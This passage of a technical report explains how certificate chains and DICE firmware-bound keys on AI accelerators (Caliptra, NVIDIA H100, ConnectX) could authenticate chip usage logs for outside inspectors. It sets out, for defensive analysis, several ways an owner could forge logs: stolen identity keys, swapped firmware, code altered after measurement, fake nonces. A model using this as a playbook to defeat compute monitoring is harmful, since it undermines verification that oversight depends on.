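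Even revision 2.1 of the specification has "Caliptra 1.0" in the subject name, so a verifier can't use the name to tell whether the chip could authenticate its signing request. The vendor has to supply the version separately.

An inspector would use the device identifier to match a log to a chip on the owner's declared list. The fuses that hold it include a code for the type of identifier and a 128-bit manufacturer serial number, and the chip copies the identifier into the certificates it creates. Caliptra doesn't use the identifier to calculate the key, so chips would still work and obtain certificates if the tester burned in the wrong number or gave two chips the same one. OpenTitan includes its 256-bit identifier when calculating the chip's identity, so a chip with a different identifier has a different key. With either design, the inspector should look for two certificates with the same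 identifier and different keys, which could mean that somebody got a second key certified under a real chip's identifier.

The year 9999 is the X.509 convention for a certificate with no expiry date. It lets an inspector in 2040 check a usage log entry from 2027 without the certificate having lapsed. However, if a key leaks, its certificate will look valid until someone revokes it and the verifier finds out. Websites usually renew their certificates every few months, which limits how long a thief can use a stolen key. The CHIPS Alliance specification describes the chip's certificate as non-renewable. It recommends, but does not require, that the vendor run an online revocation service and put the address in the certificate. A verifier should decide before the first inspection how it will learn of revocations.

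The permission to sign certificates matters most because it makes each accelerator a small certificate authority, able to certify the keys it derives from its firmware at each start. The identity key is not permitted to sign ordinary data, so a strict verifier should reject a log entry signed directly with it. The start-up code enforces this limit on the chip by erasing the private key immediately after signing the next certificate in the chain, before any updatable firmware runs.

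Anyone who steals the identity key gains the same permission. The thief can create a new key, write a certificate for it that contains the approved firmware's measurement, and sign that certificate with the stolen key. The chain will verify up to the vendor. After a leak, the chain is therefore no longer reliable evidence of which firmware was running or which chip made the log. The limit of five intermediate certificates doesn't prevent this, since the attacker needs only as many as a genuine chip. Caliptra's chain has four certificates below the vendor's, so a verifier could reject longer chains without rejecting any unmodified chip.

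### The chains on NVIDIA's products

A production chain usually has at least one authority between the root and the device. If the root key signed every chip's certificate, it would have to be in use all day, perhaps in several factories. Vendors prefer to keep the root key in a protected place and use it rarely, to certify the lower authorities that sign chip certificates.

Gu and colleagues extracted the H100's certificate chain by intercepting the functions that NVIDIA's driver and attestation software use to fetch it. The chain has five certificates. NVIDIA's self-signed root certificate is at the top, followed by a model certificate, presumably for one family of chips, and a provisioner certificate. The provisioner signs the device identity certificate, which is unique to each GPU. The device identity key then signs an attestation certificate for the key that signs the GPU's reports.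 The work's preprint, *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), describes the same five certificates.

The GPU supplies only the device identity and attestation certificates. The other three come from the driver, which runs on the owner's computer. NVIDIA's verification software therefore replaces the driver's root certificate with its own stored copy. Otherwise an owner could invent a root, build a false chain beneath it and pass every signature check. The driver can safely supply the model and provisioner certificates, because a forged one would not verify against the genuine root. The software also checks with an NVIDIA server whether any certificate has been withdrawn, and requests the GPU's report only if the chain passes.

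The chain proves that NVIDIA's provisioner signed the device's public key, but it doesn't show how NVIDIA established that the key was in a GPU. A government that wants to rely on H100 logs would need NVIDIA to explain that step, much as CHIPS Alliance has for Caliptra.

NVIDIA has published outlines of the certificate chains for some networking equipment used alongside GPUs in data centres. Its *ConnectX-9 Certificates* describes a chain of six certificates for a network card. The top three come in the device's software image. The factory adds the fourth and stores it in write-protected memory. The card creates the fifth and sixth each time it starts, and these contain hashes of its hardware configuration and firmware. *ConnectX-8 Certificates* and *BlueField-3 Certificates* describe the same arrangement for the previous card and for a processor that takes over networking work from a server.

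X.509 certificates label each added field with a registered number, and the three products don't all use the same number for their firmware hashes. ConnectX-8 and BlueField-3 follow an older draft of the DICE standard and use a number that the register reserves for a different field. ConnectX-9 uses another number. Software that follows the register strictly could misread a genuine ConnectX-8 certificate, so an inspector's software needs an exception for each affected product.

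NVIDIA's *TPM Certificates* covers a switch tray, a rack-mounted unit of network switches. The tray's signing key is in a trusted platform module (TPM), a separate security chip. NVIDIA's root certifies a headquarters authority, which certifies an authority for each manufacturing facility. The facility's authority then certifies the key in each TPM.

| Position in the chain | H100 | ConnectX-8, ConnectX-9 and BlueField-3 | Switch tray |
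|---|---|---|---|
| Root | NVIDIA root | Level 1 | NVIDIA identity root |
| Middle authority | Model | Level 2 | TPM identity authority at headquarters |
| Authority that signs devices | Provisioner | Level 3 | Authority for a manufacturing facility |
| Certificate for one device | Device identity | Level 4 | Attestation key in the TPM |
| Certificates below it | Attestation | Levels 5 and 6 | None |

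The TPM also contains a second key, which its manufacturer has certified. NVIDIA could use this key to avoid certifying a signing key that is on a laptop in the test house. Under the usual TPM procedure, the authority encrypts a challenge that only the TPM holding the certified key can decrypt, and only if the new signing key is in the same TPM. If NVIDIA follows that procedure, the factory needs no secret shared by all devices, but the inspector has to trust the TPM's manufacturer as well as NVIDIA. Accelerators with built-in identity keys have no second manufacturer to vouch for them.

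### What a separate authority for each factory buys

Suppose a vendor has three factories, each of which has certified 100,000 accelerators, and an intruder gains control of the HSM at one of them. The intruder can have any number of fake chips certified. If all three factories use the same authority, a verifier has to stop trusting the certificates for all 300,000 chips. If each factory has its own authority, the vendor revokes only the compromised one, and the certificates for the other 200,000 chips remain valid. The root key was never in a factory, so the vendor can use it to set up a replacement authority, and verifiers can keep the root they have stored.

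The 100,000 genuine chips from the affected factory still lose their certificates, although their keys are sound. The vendor can certify them again if it has a reliable list of their public keys from before the break-in. If the old signature is burned into fuses, the vendor would have to distribute the new certificate outside the chip, for example with the driver. Sorting certificates by date won't separate genuine ones from forgeries, because an intruder who controls the signing key can write any start date. An inspector who had copied the list of certificates before the break-in could separate them.

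Separate authorities also make some forgeries easier to catch. Each certificate shows which authority signed it, so an inspector can compare it with shipping records. If the records place a chip in one factory but another factory's authority signed its certificate, the mismatch needs an explanation. Caliptra provides fuses for the identifier of the HSM used in manufacture, which a vendor could use to narrow the investigation to a single HSM.

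Separate authorities help only if somebody notices the intrusion, and the reported theft of SIM keys from Gemalto stayed hidden for about five years. If an intrusion at a certificate authority stayed hidden that long, the false certificates would pass every check during that time. Separate authorities also don't protect against whoever controls the root, who can create another authority.

A provisioner issues the device identity certificates on an H100, and the provisioner's own certificate comes with the driver. The same driver package serves many GPUs, so many of them presumably share a provisioner. Gu and colleagues don't establish whether NVIDIA has a separate provisioner for each factory. NVIDIA's switch trays use per-facility certificate authorities, but that doesn't show whether its GPUs do too.

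### When the owner signs instead of the vendor

Trippel and colleagues distinguish three provisioning scenarios. In two of them, the owner signs the device certificate. The scenarios also differ in what reaches the data centre.

| Scenario | Who sets up the secret | Who signs the certificate | What arrives at the data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor is also the owner | The owner | The owner, during production or later from a stored request | A chip the owner has provisioned itself |
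| A vendor builds for one owner | The vendor | The owner, when the chips arrive | A chip with a secret but no certificate |
| A vendor sells on the open market | The vendor | The vendor | A chip with a secret and a certificate |

In all three, the production tester collects the signing request. A cloud company may well prefer to sign its own certificates, because that gives it one root for its whole fleet and limits the harm from a later break-in at the vendor. These reasons are good only when the cloud company is the verifier. If it is the party under inspection, controlling the provisioning CA lets it certify a key on an ordinary server as easily as one in an accelerator, and log entries signed with either key will look the same.

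When a vendor builds for one owner, an inspector can work around this. The vendor collects the requests and sends them to the owner, so it can also give the inspector a copy. Any certificate the owner has issued for a key not in those requests then needs an explanation. The vendor could also issue its own certificates for the same keys, which for the inspector would turn the second scenario into the third.

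A company that makes chips for itself has no separate vendor to supply the list. An outside test house might supply it, if the company uses one, or the inspector could have someone attend final test and record the requests as they leave the chips. Storing requests for later signing adds a risk, because somebody might add an extra one to the database. The HSM should therefore check each request's authentication code when it signs, even if another machine checked the code when the request arrived.

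### Accelerators from other companies

The question of who signs also applies to accelerators that NVIDIA doesn't make. AMD sells its Instinct accelerators to outside customers, as Intel does with Gaudi, so the vendor would naturally issue the certificate, as in the open-market scenario. Google designed its TPUs, and Amazon its Trainium chips, largely for their own data centres, so they fit the scenario where the vendor is also the owner. An inspector from another country checking Huawei's Ascend chips would have to accept a root key held by a Chinese company, just as a Chinese inspector checking an H100 would have to accept one held by NVIDIA.

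An inspector should be careful about inferring an accelerator's design from its maker's other work. AMD runs a certificate service for its server processors, but it may certify Instinct GPUs differently. Google engineers helped write Caliptra's provisioning guidance, and people from AMD, Google, Broadcom and NVIDIA contributed to the Open Compute Project's draft. But a company can help write a specification without using it in a particular chip.

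For any of these accelerators, an inspector should ask the vendor for the complete certificate chain from a production chip and for the root's public key, delivered by a route that the chip's owner doesn't control. The vendor should also say who holds the private key for each authority in the chain, and how the authority that signs device certificates confirms that a public key came from a chip. If the vendor can provide only the certificates and root key, the inspector can check that the signatures are valid but has no independent reason to believe that the device's key is in an accelerator.

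## Deriving keys that depend on the firmware: the DICE layers

The chip's identity key is the same whichever firmware is running. The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE) gives the chip a different key for each firmware it starts, so altered firmware can still sign log entries, but not with the approved firmware's key.

### From sensors to data centres

DICE grew out of RIoT, a Microsoft project for securing cheap connected devices such as sensors. The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that also standardises the TPM, turned the idea into a specification.

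*DICE⋆* (Tao, Rastogi and colleagues, 2021) notes that checking the vendor's signature on firmware still lets an attacker start an old, flawed version that the vendor signed. Measured boot also records what actually started. Each program hashes the next one before running it, and the device later reports the hashes. A TPM can store and sign them, but many small devices can't spare the money, power or space for a separate chip. DICE needs only a secret, a way to block access to it and, by the estimate in Google's *Open Profile for DICE*, about 8 kilobytes of fixed code besides the cryptography.

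The advantage of using DICE in an accelerator is that the key and the measurements are inside the accelerator itself, where they are much harder to interfere with. CHIPS Alliance warns that a reasonably skilled attacker with physical access can get around a separate security chip, for example by inserting a device into the wiring around it. Saving the cost of a TPM is hardly a reason to use DICE here, since a TPM would barely affect an accelerator's price.

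*The Lazarus Effect* (2020) names NXP and Microchip, two makers of small controllers, among the companies that had adopted DICE. By then, Tao and colleagues had already listed sending sensitive data to a machine-learning accelerator in the cloud, in the slides for their talk, as one reason to check what code a remote device is running.

### One boot, step by step

The Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) describes what happens each time a device resets:

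1. The reset starts the DICE engine, usually a piece of code in read-only memory, and gives it access to the device secret.
2. The engine measures the first measured code, which is the first firmware the device will run. It can also measure hardware settings that affect how that firmware behaves.
3. It mixes the device secret with the measurement, using a function that nobody can feasibly reverse. The result is the Compound Device Identifier (CDI). Despite its name, the CDI is a secret and not a label.
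4. It blocks access to the device secret until the next reset. Some chips use memory that allows only one read, and others have a circuit that allows reads only while the processor is executing the engine's own instructions.
5. It erases any remaining copies of the device secret from working memory.
6. It puts the CDI where only the first measured code can reach it, and starts that code.

The engine blocks access to the device secret before the first measured code runs, so that code cannot read the secret even if it is hostile.

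An open debug port could undo this by letting an engineer read the secret in step 2 or 3. The specification therefore allows a port to open only at reset, or later at the request of software that runs after the engine. While the port is open, any attempt to read the device secret, even by the engine, must fail or return an unrelated value.

Earlier versions of the specification called the first measured code the "first mutable code". The Trusted Computing Group changed the name because this code is sometimes in read-only memory and can't change. Caliptra's documents still use the old name.

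### The two formulas

The specification gives two ways to calculate the CDI in step 3:

CDI = H(UDS || H(FMC))

CDI = HMAC(UDS, H(FMC))

UDS is the device secret, FMC is the first measured code, H is a hash function, and || joins two values end to end. With the plain hash, the engine hashes the firmware, appends the result to the secret, and hashes the whole. HMAC is a standard construction that uses the secret as a key. It hashes the key with the message, then hashes the key again with that result.

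The Trusted Computing Group recommends HMAC over a plain hash as better protection for the secret. It rates HMAC's strength in bits as the full length of the hash function's output, and a plain hash's as only about half that. With SHA-384, which has a 384-bit output, that means 384 bits against 192, and every extra bit doubles an attacker's work. The plain hash gets half because hash functions are usually rated by how hard it is to find any two inputs with the same output. Recovering a device secret is harder than that, so the practical difference is probably smaller than the figures suggest, and no foreseeable computer could search 192 bits anyway.

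HMAC also prevents length-extension attacks. With some common hash functions, including SHA-256, anyone who knows the hash of a secret followed by a message can calculate the hash of the same secret followed by a longer message, without knowing the secret. This attack has no obvious use against DICE, because a measurement has a fixed length.

Neither formula can make up for a short device secret. If the secret has 128 bits, an attacker can search for it directly, so every key the chip derives has at most 128 bits of security. Google requires at least 256 bits.

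The 2024 specification lets the manufacturer use either formula, though Tao and colleagues describe HMAC as the prescribed method. The choice doesn't affect compatibility, because a verifier never sees the CDI. An inspector who wants to know which formula a chip uses has to ask the manufacturer.

### From one secret to a chain of layers

An accelerator starts several programs in turn. If the chip measured only the first, somebody could alter a later one, such as the program that counts operations, without changing any key. Each program, or layer, therefore repeats the DICE calculation for the next:

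CDI of layer *n* + 1 = KDF(CDI of layer *n*, measurement of layer *n* + 1)

KDF stands for key derivation function, and HMAC can serve as one. Before starting the next layer, the current layer measures it, derives a CDI for it, and uses that CDI to generate a key pair. The current layer then uses its own private key to sign a certificate containing the new public key and the measurement. Finally, it erases its own CDI or blocks access to it, and starts the next layer.

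For the last step, Google requires that a later layer never obtain an earlier layer's CDI, and that the earlier layer never calculate with it on request. If layer 2 started an altered layer 3 but left its own CDI readable, the altered program could put that CDI and the approved program's measurement into the formula and get the same secret the approved program would have received. Measurements are public, so only the secrecy of the earlier CDI prevents this.

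A change to any layer changes that layer's keys and those of every layer after it, while earlier keys stay the same. In the version Tao and colleagues describe, the first measured code derives the permanent identity key from its own CDI, so fixing a bug in that code gives the chip a new identity and invalidates the vendor's certificate. Google and CHIPS Alliance instead have the chip derive the identity key from the device secret without using any firmware measurement, so the certificate remains valid whatever firmware runs. This design looks more suitable for an accelerator that has to remain on an inspector's list for years.

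In Google's profile, each CDI depends on the code and also on configuration data, the authority whose firmware signatures the chip accepts, the operating mode (such as normal or debug), and an optional hidden value that never appears in a certificate. The profile also defines a second CDI, for encrypting stored data, which leaves out the code and configuration so that the data stays readable after an update. This second CDI is unsuitable for deriving the log-signing key, because different firmware from the same authority would then sign with the same key.

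Google's profile also shows how to catch a chip that never received a device secret. Such a chip uses all zeros in its place, so anyone could calculate its keys. The factory therefore checks that an all-zero secret does not produce the same CDIs as the finished chip.

The certificates the chip issues need standard fields for the measurements. The Trusted Computing Group's *DICE Attestation Architecture* (2026) defines these fields. The latest version, a July 2026 draft for public comment, carries a warning not to design products from it.

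An inspector can't rely on the dates on these certificates, because the chip has no reliable clock when it issues them. Google suggests a start date of 22 March 2018, the day the Trusted Computing Group published the DICE specification. In Caliptra, the certificate for the owner-renewable key starts on 1 January 2023 on every chip.

### Caliptra from identity key to log key

Caliptra applies the method in five steps, each starting from the secret that the previous step produced. CHIPS Alliance describes the first three in the start-up code specification and the last two in the main specification.

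| Key pair | What the chip mixes in | Who signs the certificate | What the chip then erases or withholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device identity key | A fixed label, but no measurement | The vendor's provisioning CA | Device secret |
| Owner-renewable identity key | Field entropy, the random bits an owner can burn in after delivery | Device identity key | Device identity private key and field entropy |
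| Key for the first measured code | Security settings, vendor's key, owner's key, hash of the code | Owner-renewable key | Owner-renewable private key |
| Key for the runtime firmware | Hash of the runtime firmware | Key for the first measured code | Private key and CDI of the first measured code |
| Leaf key, for signing data | Measurements of other firmware on the accelerator | Key for the runtime firmware | Depends on the caller's request |

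The first two key pairs don't depend on the firmware, because the start-up code derives them before loading it. The start-up code starts the firmware only if both the vendor and the owner have signed it. It then builds up the inputs for the third key pair in a measurement register. Software can't set this register to a chosen value. It can only extend it, which means the chip hashes the old contents together with a new item, so the final value depends on every item and on their order. The first item is a group of settings that includes the production stage, whether debugging is open, and the firmware's security version number. The next items are the vendor's public key, the owner's public key and the hash of the first measured code.

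If the key derivation includes the debug state, a chip started with its debug port open has different firmware-bound keys than in normal use, and its certificate is marked "debug". Caliptra's hardware also clears all stored keys and replaces the device secret with a publicly known test value when somebody opens debugging on a finished chip. The chip can't calculate its genuine keys again until the port is locked and the chip has been power-cycled.

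The key derivation includes the owner's key so that an outsider can tell which owner approved the firmware. The vendor must also sign the firmware, so the owner can't approve an altered version alone. If the chip's fuses contain a hash of the owner's key, the start-up code rejects firmware signed with any other owner key. Otherwise, it accepts whatever owner key comes with the firmware and mixes that key into the derivation.

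The certificate for the first measured code contains one hash of the code and another that covers the settings and both public keys. The second hash will therefore differ between two owners running identical firmware with identical settings. An inspector can compare the code's hash with the vendor's reference values, but has to recalculate the second hash for each owner.

Caliptra keeps its CDIs and private keys in a key vault, which is hardware storage that software can use but not read. To sign something, firmware tells the hardware which slot to use and gets back a signature. An attacker who takes over the runtime firmware could probably sign false entries for as long as the break-in lasted, but shouldn't be able to copy the key and keep signing elsewhere.

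### Reaching the firmware that does the counting

Caliptra occupies less than a square millimetre of a large chip, and its runtime firmware doesn't run the accelerator. Other firmware schedules the work and would read the usage meter, which makes it the most attractive target for an attacker. If the log key were tied only to Caliptra's own firmware, an attacker could alter this other firmware without changing the key.

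The DICE Protection Environment (DPE) closes part of this gap. It is a Trusted Computing Group design for a service that holds CDIs and derives keys for other programs without exposing the secrets to them. Other parts of the accelerator send measurements to Caliptra, whose DPE service derives the leaf key from them. According to CHIPS Alliance, the service lets a program use a leaf key only while the measurements in the key's certificate match the current state. If the metering firmware is replaced with a different version and the chip reports the change, the old leaf key becomes unavailable.

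Caliptra 2.x can run in two modes, which differ in what measures the firmware. In subsystem mode, Caliptra checks and measures the firmware for the chip's main controller before allowing it to run. In passive mode, each piece of the accelerator's firmware measures the next one and sends Caliptra the result, so malicious firmware could send the approved measurement and start something else. CHIPS Alliance's threat table lists manipulated measurements from the rest of the chip but gives no countermeasure for them. Subsystem mode therefore seems clearly preferable for usage logs, at least for the firmware that reads the meter.

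Caliptra can store only eight measurements before its own firmware has loaded. If the accelerator needs more, it has to disable attestation until the next start from power-off, because the record would be incomplete.

The DPE is newer than the rest of DICE. In a 2024 talk, Mihalcea said it was still being standardised and suggested that formal modelling could help find remaining problems. An inspector should ask which revision a vendor has implemented.

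### Two chips and two firmware versions

Suppose an owner has two accelerators, A and B, with device secrets *S*A and *S*B. The approved firmware is *F*1. Somebody changes one byte of *F*1 to produce *F*2, which records half of every count. For simplicity, each chip measures a single piece of firmware with the HMAC formula.

| | Approved firmware *F*1 | Altered firmware *F*2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip A | HMAC(*S*A, H(*F*1)) gives key A1 | HMAC(*S*A, H(*F*2)) gives key A2 |
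| Chip B | HMAC(*S*B, H(*F*1)) gives key B1 | HMAC(*S*B, H(*F*2)) gives key B2 |

Although *F*1 and *F*2 differ in only one byte, a good hash function makes H(*F*1) and H(*F*2) look unrelated. With SHA-384, about 192 of the 384 bits will differ. HMAC scrambles the result again, and the chip generates the key pair from the output. Knowing A2 doesn't usefully help someone find A1, and neither does knowing B1, even though both chips measured the same firmware.

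The measurement H(*F*1) is the same on both chips, so the vendor can publish one reference value for each firmware version. An owner with 100,000 chips and three versions has 300,000 firmware-bound keys, but the inspector doesn't need a list of them because each chip supplies a certificate that links its key to its identity and to one of the three measurements.

DICE does not stop chip A from running the altered firmware *F*2. Unless something else prevents it, the chip will start *F*2 and give A2 a valid certificate containing H(*F*2). Checking the signatures alone will not reveal the change, so the inspector must also compare H(*F*2) with the reference values.

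The calculation includes no random value or date, so restarting chip A with *F*1 always gives A1. An owner could run *F*2 overnight, go back to *F*1 in the morning, and sign new entries with the same key as the day before. The night's entries would be missing or carry A2's signature. A1's signature on the other entries doesn't show what happened overnight, so the inspector has to find the gap from the entry numbers and the running total.

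### What a forger would have to break

The owner of chip A wants *F*2 to sign with A1. The owner could attempt this in six ways, and the claim that DICE prevents it depends on an assumption about each.

- The owner could calculate A1 from the device secret. This fails if nobody kept a copy at the factory, nobody can read the fuses, and the block on the secret holds until the next reset.
- *F*2 could try to work backwards from the CDI it receives. This fails if the mixing function is one-way.
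- A programmer could keep adjusting *F*2 until its hash matches H(*F*1). This fails if the hash function is sound.
- The owner could let the engine measure *F*1 and then swap in *F*2. This fails if the engine runs the same copy that it measured. Tao and colleagues call it crucial that the engine start the copy already in working memory. It also has to run undisturbed, since a well-timed voltage pulse can make a processor skip an instruction.
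- An attacker could steal A1 or its CDI from *F*1 while *F*1 is running. This fails if the approved firmware has no flaw that leaks them.
- *F*2 could create a new key and obtain a certificate for it that contains H(*F*1). This fails if every earlier layer has erased or locked its signing key, and none of them can be tricked into certifying a false measurement.

The two assumptions about the cryptography are the safest. An attacker without a laboratory probably has the best chance with a leak from the approved firmware, because that firmware is much larger than the engine and handles requests from outside. The Trusted Computing Group warns that a leaked CDI may let an attacker impersonate the device. A stolen CDI also remains useful, because it is the same at every boot until the firmware changes. A state with a good laboratory may prefer to attack the fuses or disturb the engine.

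### What the DICE⋆ proof covers

A bug in the engine could break several of these assumptions at once, and the vendor can't correct code in read-only memory. Tao and colleagues therefore wrote DICE⋆, which they describe as the first formally verified implementation of the engine and the first code it measures. They used a programming language whose checker accepts code only if it can prove that the code does what the programmer specified. Another tool then translates the code into C.

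Tao and colleagues proved that the code produces the CDI, keys and certificates that their formal version of the specification requires, that no secret flows directly into the outputs, and that the code has no memory errors such as buffer overflows. The instructions it executes and the memory addresses it uses don't depend on the secrets, so an attacker who measures its timing or watches the processor's cache shouldn't learn anything about them.

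The proof covers the code that writes certificates. Programmers often make mistakes with the certificate format, and an error there could let a device start malicious firmware while certifying a good version. The researchers installed DICE⋆ on a small commercial processor, the STM32H753ZI, and compared it with a handwritten version. DICE⋆ had little or no effect on code size or start-up time, so speed is a weak reason for vendors to reject verification.

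The proof depends on components that the researchers trusted without verifying. These include the checker, the translator, the C compiler (unless the vendor uses a verified one), and the hardware-specific code, including the part that blocks access to the device secret. The researchers also assumed that the manufacturer certifies only genuine devices. They excluded attacks that disturb the processor, read secrets with an electron microscope, or steal them during manufacture.

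Those exclusions cover much of what a state could do to an accelerator it owns, though they make sense for a cheap sensor. CHIPS Alliance does count deliberate disturbance of the processor among the attacks Caliptra must resist, but it also excludes opening the package. The DICE⋆ proof doesn't cover Caliptra, whose start-up code is mostly in Rust. This programming language prevents many memory errors, but using it doesn't prove that the code derives the right key or certifies the right measurement.

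### The engine measures everything except itself

The Trusted Computing Group permits a DICE engine to be either immutable after manufacture or updatable through a secure process that its manufacturer controls. The specification allows updates because complex chips may need repairs to the engine or to something it relies on.

An update to the engine normally leaves the CDI unchanged, because the engine measures other code but not itself. The chip's keys and certificates can therefore all stay the same. The Trusted Computing Group acknowledges that such updates "must be inherently trusted". A new engine could start altered firmware while mixing the approved firmware's measurement into the CDI, and the usage log's signatures and certificates would all still pass verification. An immutable engine removes this risk after manufacture, but the inspector still has to establish that the original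 engine measures firmware correctly.

A similar problem arises when a vendor adds DICE to an existing chip as ordinary firmware. Google notes that changes to that firmware, or to anything that runs before it, may not change the CDIs, and that security falls as more code runs outside DICE. An inspector should ask for a list of all the code that runs before the first measurement and who can change it.

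### Code that changes after the measurement

DICE measures code when it starts, and a training run can keep an accelerator busy for weeks. A key that the chip derived on the first day may still be signing entries on the thirtieth. *A TOCTOU Attack on DICE Attestation* (2022) showed that code altered after the boot measurement can continue to use the key that the chip derived for the original code. (TOCTOU stands for time of check to time of use.)

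The same work compares possible remedies. A vendor can fix the flaws through firmware updates or avoid many of them by rewriting the firmware in Rust, and neither needs extra hardware. However, a flaw may go unnoticed for a long time and somebody then has to write the patch, while replacing existing code with Rust is a lot of work. Caliptra's hardware locks the memory that holds its own instructions once the start-up code has loaded them. The lock doesn't cover the accelerator's other firmware, so a vendor would need an equivalent for the code that reads the meter.

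Regular restarts would limit how long altered code could go unmeasured, but only if the power is cut each time. CHIPS Alliance designed Caliptra's start-up code to save time by skipping both the key derivation and the firmware check when the chip resets without losing power, and the firmware already in memory stays there. An inspector who wants a fresh measurement every week therefore has to require a weekly power-off. Even then, an attacker who knows a working flaw can exploit it again after each restart.

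Caliptra also allows authorised updates without a restart, so measuring only the current firmware can miss a flawed version that ran earlier. Suppose one chip goes from version A to B and then C, while another goes straight from A to C. Both now run C, but if B had a flaw, only the first chip was exposed to it. Caliptra therefore keeps one measurement of the current firmware and another that accumulates every version since power-on. CHIPS Alliance has the DPE mix the cumulative value into each leaf key and include it in the certificate. The owner supplies a list of versions, and the inspector recalculates the value from it. If the first chip's owner leaves out B, the result won't match the value in the certificate. However, the cumulative value records only updates made through Caliptra's normal process, so it doesn't change if an attacker uses a flaw to alter code in memory.

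## Signing a usage entry and checking it

A valid signature under a firmware-bound key shows that a particular chip running particular firmware signed a given string of bytes. Those bytes have to contain anything else the inspector wants to know. If a field is missing, an owner may be able to build a false history out of genuine entries.

### What an entry has to contain

An entry with only a serial number, an entry number, a running total and a firmware measurement still allows several frauds. The layout below is one way to prevent them. It omits the firmware measurement because the signing key's certificate already contains it.

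| Field | Bytes | Fraud that its absence permits |
|---|---|---|
| Format label | 4 | Getting the key to sign other data, then presenting that data as an entry |
| Device identifier | 16 | Submitting an idle chip's entries again for a busy chip |
| Entry number | 8 | Deleting entries, or hiding how many are missing |
| Boot count | 4 | Running other firmware overnight, then resuming the log |
| Running total of operations | 16 | Dropping an entry and the work it recorded |
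| Hash of the previous entry | 48 | Giving two inspectors different versions of the past |
| Inspector's random number | 32 | Preparing idle entries in advance and handing them over later |

The boot count is the main defence against an owner who switches firmware. If altered firmware writes no entries, the approved firmware continues from the next entry number when it runs again, leaving no gap in the numbering. The boot count, however, rises every time the chip starts. If Monday's last entry gives boot 41 and Tuesday's first gives boot 43, the chip started once in between without logging anything. For this to work, hardware or fixed start-up code must raise the count, and firmware must be unable to lower it.

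The random number prevents an owner from stockpiling entries. Without it, an owner who controls the chip's clock could speed it up, collect a week of idle entries in an afternoon, and then run unlogged firmware while handing over the prepared entries one by one. If the inspector sends a random number at 9:00 and receives an entry containing it at 9:01, the chip must have written the entry within that minute, whatever its own clock shows.

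A chip without a live link to the inspector could use public random values, such as those the US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes every minute. These also show only the earliest time an entry could have been signed, so the inspector still has to record when each entry, or its hash, arrives. In its 2026 draft, the Trusted Computing Group recommends that evidence include how long a change could have gone undetected, and leaves the verifier to decide whether that period is acceptable.

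A 64-bit field is too small for a running total of individual operations. It can hold about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, so at 10¹⁵ operations a second it would overflow in just over five hours. The designer can use a longer field, as in the table, or count in billions of operations.

Including the previous entry's hash turns the log into a chain:

*h*(*n*) = H(entry *n*), where entry *n* contains *h*(*n* − 1)

Suppose an owner restores an old copy of the chip's log memory and gets the chip to sign a second, different entry 501. Both signatures are valid, but every later entry builds on only one of the two versions. Inspectors who compare their latest hashes will find that the hashes differ.

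A power failure could also produce two entries numbered 501, without any tampering, if the chip releases the first one before saving its new state. After restarting, it would use the same number again. The chip should therefore save the new number and hash to permanent memory before it releases the entry. If the power fails after the chip saves an entry but before it sends it, the chip can send the entry after restarting.

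The device identifier in the entry and the signing key's certificate both identify the chip. The inspector has to confirm that they match each other and the owner's declared list. Software that checks only for some valid certificate would accept a record of chip A's idle hours labeled as chip B's.

The format label matters if the same key signs anything else. A TPM starts each attestation with a fixed marker and will not use its attestation key to sign outside data that begins with that marker. The metering firmware needs a similar rule, or an owner could submit a forged entry as ordinary data and get it signed.

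*The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)*, an IETF standard by Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues, defines a common format for signed statements about a device. It includes fields for uptime, boot count, a timestamp and a boot seed, a value that distinguishes one start from another. A usage log could use this format but would have to add its own field for the operation total.

### Storing the signatures

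At one entry a minute, 100,000 chips produce 144 million entries a day. The table shows how much space the signatures take up if each chip signs every entry, and if it signs only the last entry of each hour.

| | ECDSA P-384 | ML-DSA-87 |
|---|---|---|
| One signature | 96 bytes | 4,627 bytes |
| Signing every minute, per day | 13.8 GB | 666 GB |
| Signing every hour, per day | 0.23 GB | 11.1 GB |

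Signing once an hour instead of once a minute takes one-sixtieth as many signatures and still covers every minute. Each entry contains the hash of the one before it, so changing any of the hour's 60 entries breaks the chain to the signature.

The entries themselves take another 18.4 GB a day at 128 bytes each. An owner could reduce this to little more than 2.3 GB by storing the total for each minute but the other fields only once an hour, if the chip doesn't restart and uses one random number for the whole hour. The inspector can rebuild the missing fields and recalculate the hashes.

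Disk space is a weak reason to sign less often. At 666 GB a day, a year of logs takes about 243 TB, which would fit on 13 large hard disks and cost very little compared with 100,000 accelerators. Saving space matters more if a chip has to store its own log while a connection is down. Signing every minute with ML-DSA-87 would fill 6.7 MB a day on each chip, against 0.11 MB for hourly signing. Sending 666 GB a day also takes an average of 62 megabits a second, and an owner may want a much slower link to the inspector so that nobody can use it to smuggle out a model.

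Hourly signing leaves up to an hour of entries unsigned. If the chip breaks down at minute 40, nobody can authenticate the entries since the last signature. An attacker who takes over the firmware at minute 40 could rewrite those entries. Signing every minute doesn't fully prevent rewriting, because the attacker could use the key to sign replacements for earlier entries.

An owner can't rewrite an entry unnoticed once the inspector has its hash. The chip could send its latest 48-byte hash every minute and a signature every hour, and each hour's signed chain would have to match the hashes already sent. The hashes would add 6.9 GB a day across all 100,000 chips. This seems a better use of bandwidth than sending a quantum-resistant signature every minute.

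### Signing an entry or reporting its hash

The chip could put the log's latest hash in its attestation report instead of signing entries directly with a firmware-bound key. One signature would then cover the hash, the inspector's random number and the chip's measurements.

Direct signing is simpler and doesn't require a request from an inspector. An inspector can check the signature years later with the certificate chain and the reference values. But the certificate describes the firmware as the chip measured it when deriving the key, which may have been weeks before the entry. A report can include newer measurements and the current debug setting, if the chip collects them again for each report.

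Reporting the hash is useful only if nothing except the metering firmware can write to the field that holds it. By contrast, anyone requesting a report from an H100 can choose the 32-byte random number in it. An owner could invent a log, hash it to 32 bytes, and submit the hash as the random number. The GPU would sign the report, and the certificate chain would lead to NVIDIA's root, but the signature would prove only that somebody had sent those 32 bytes to the GPU.

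The Trusted Computing Group's draft defines integrity registers, which are named fields for hashes that can accumulate changes while a device runs. A log hash would fit in one. However, the draft requires the measurements in a firmware-bound key's certificate to change whenever the CDI changes, and the CDI to change whenever those measurements change. If the log hash were in that certificate, each new entry would require a new key. A better place for the hash is a separate signed statement, which the draft calls an attribute certificate. This statement should include a random number from the requester.

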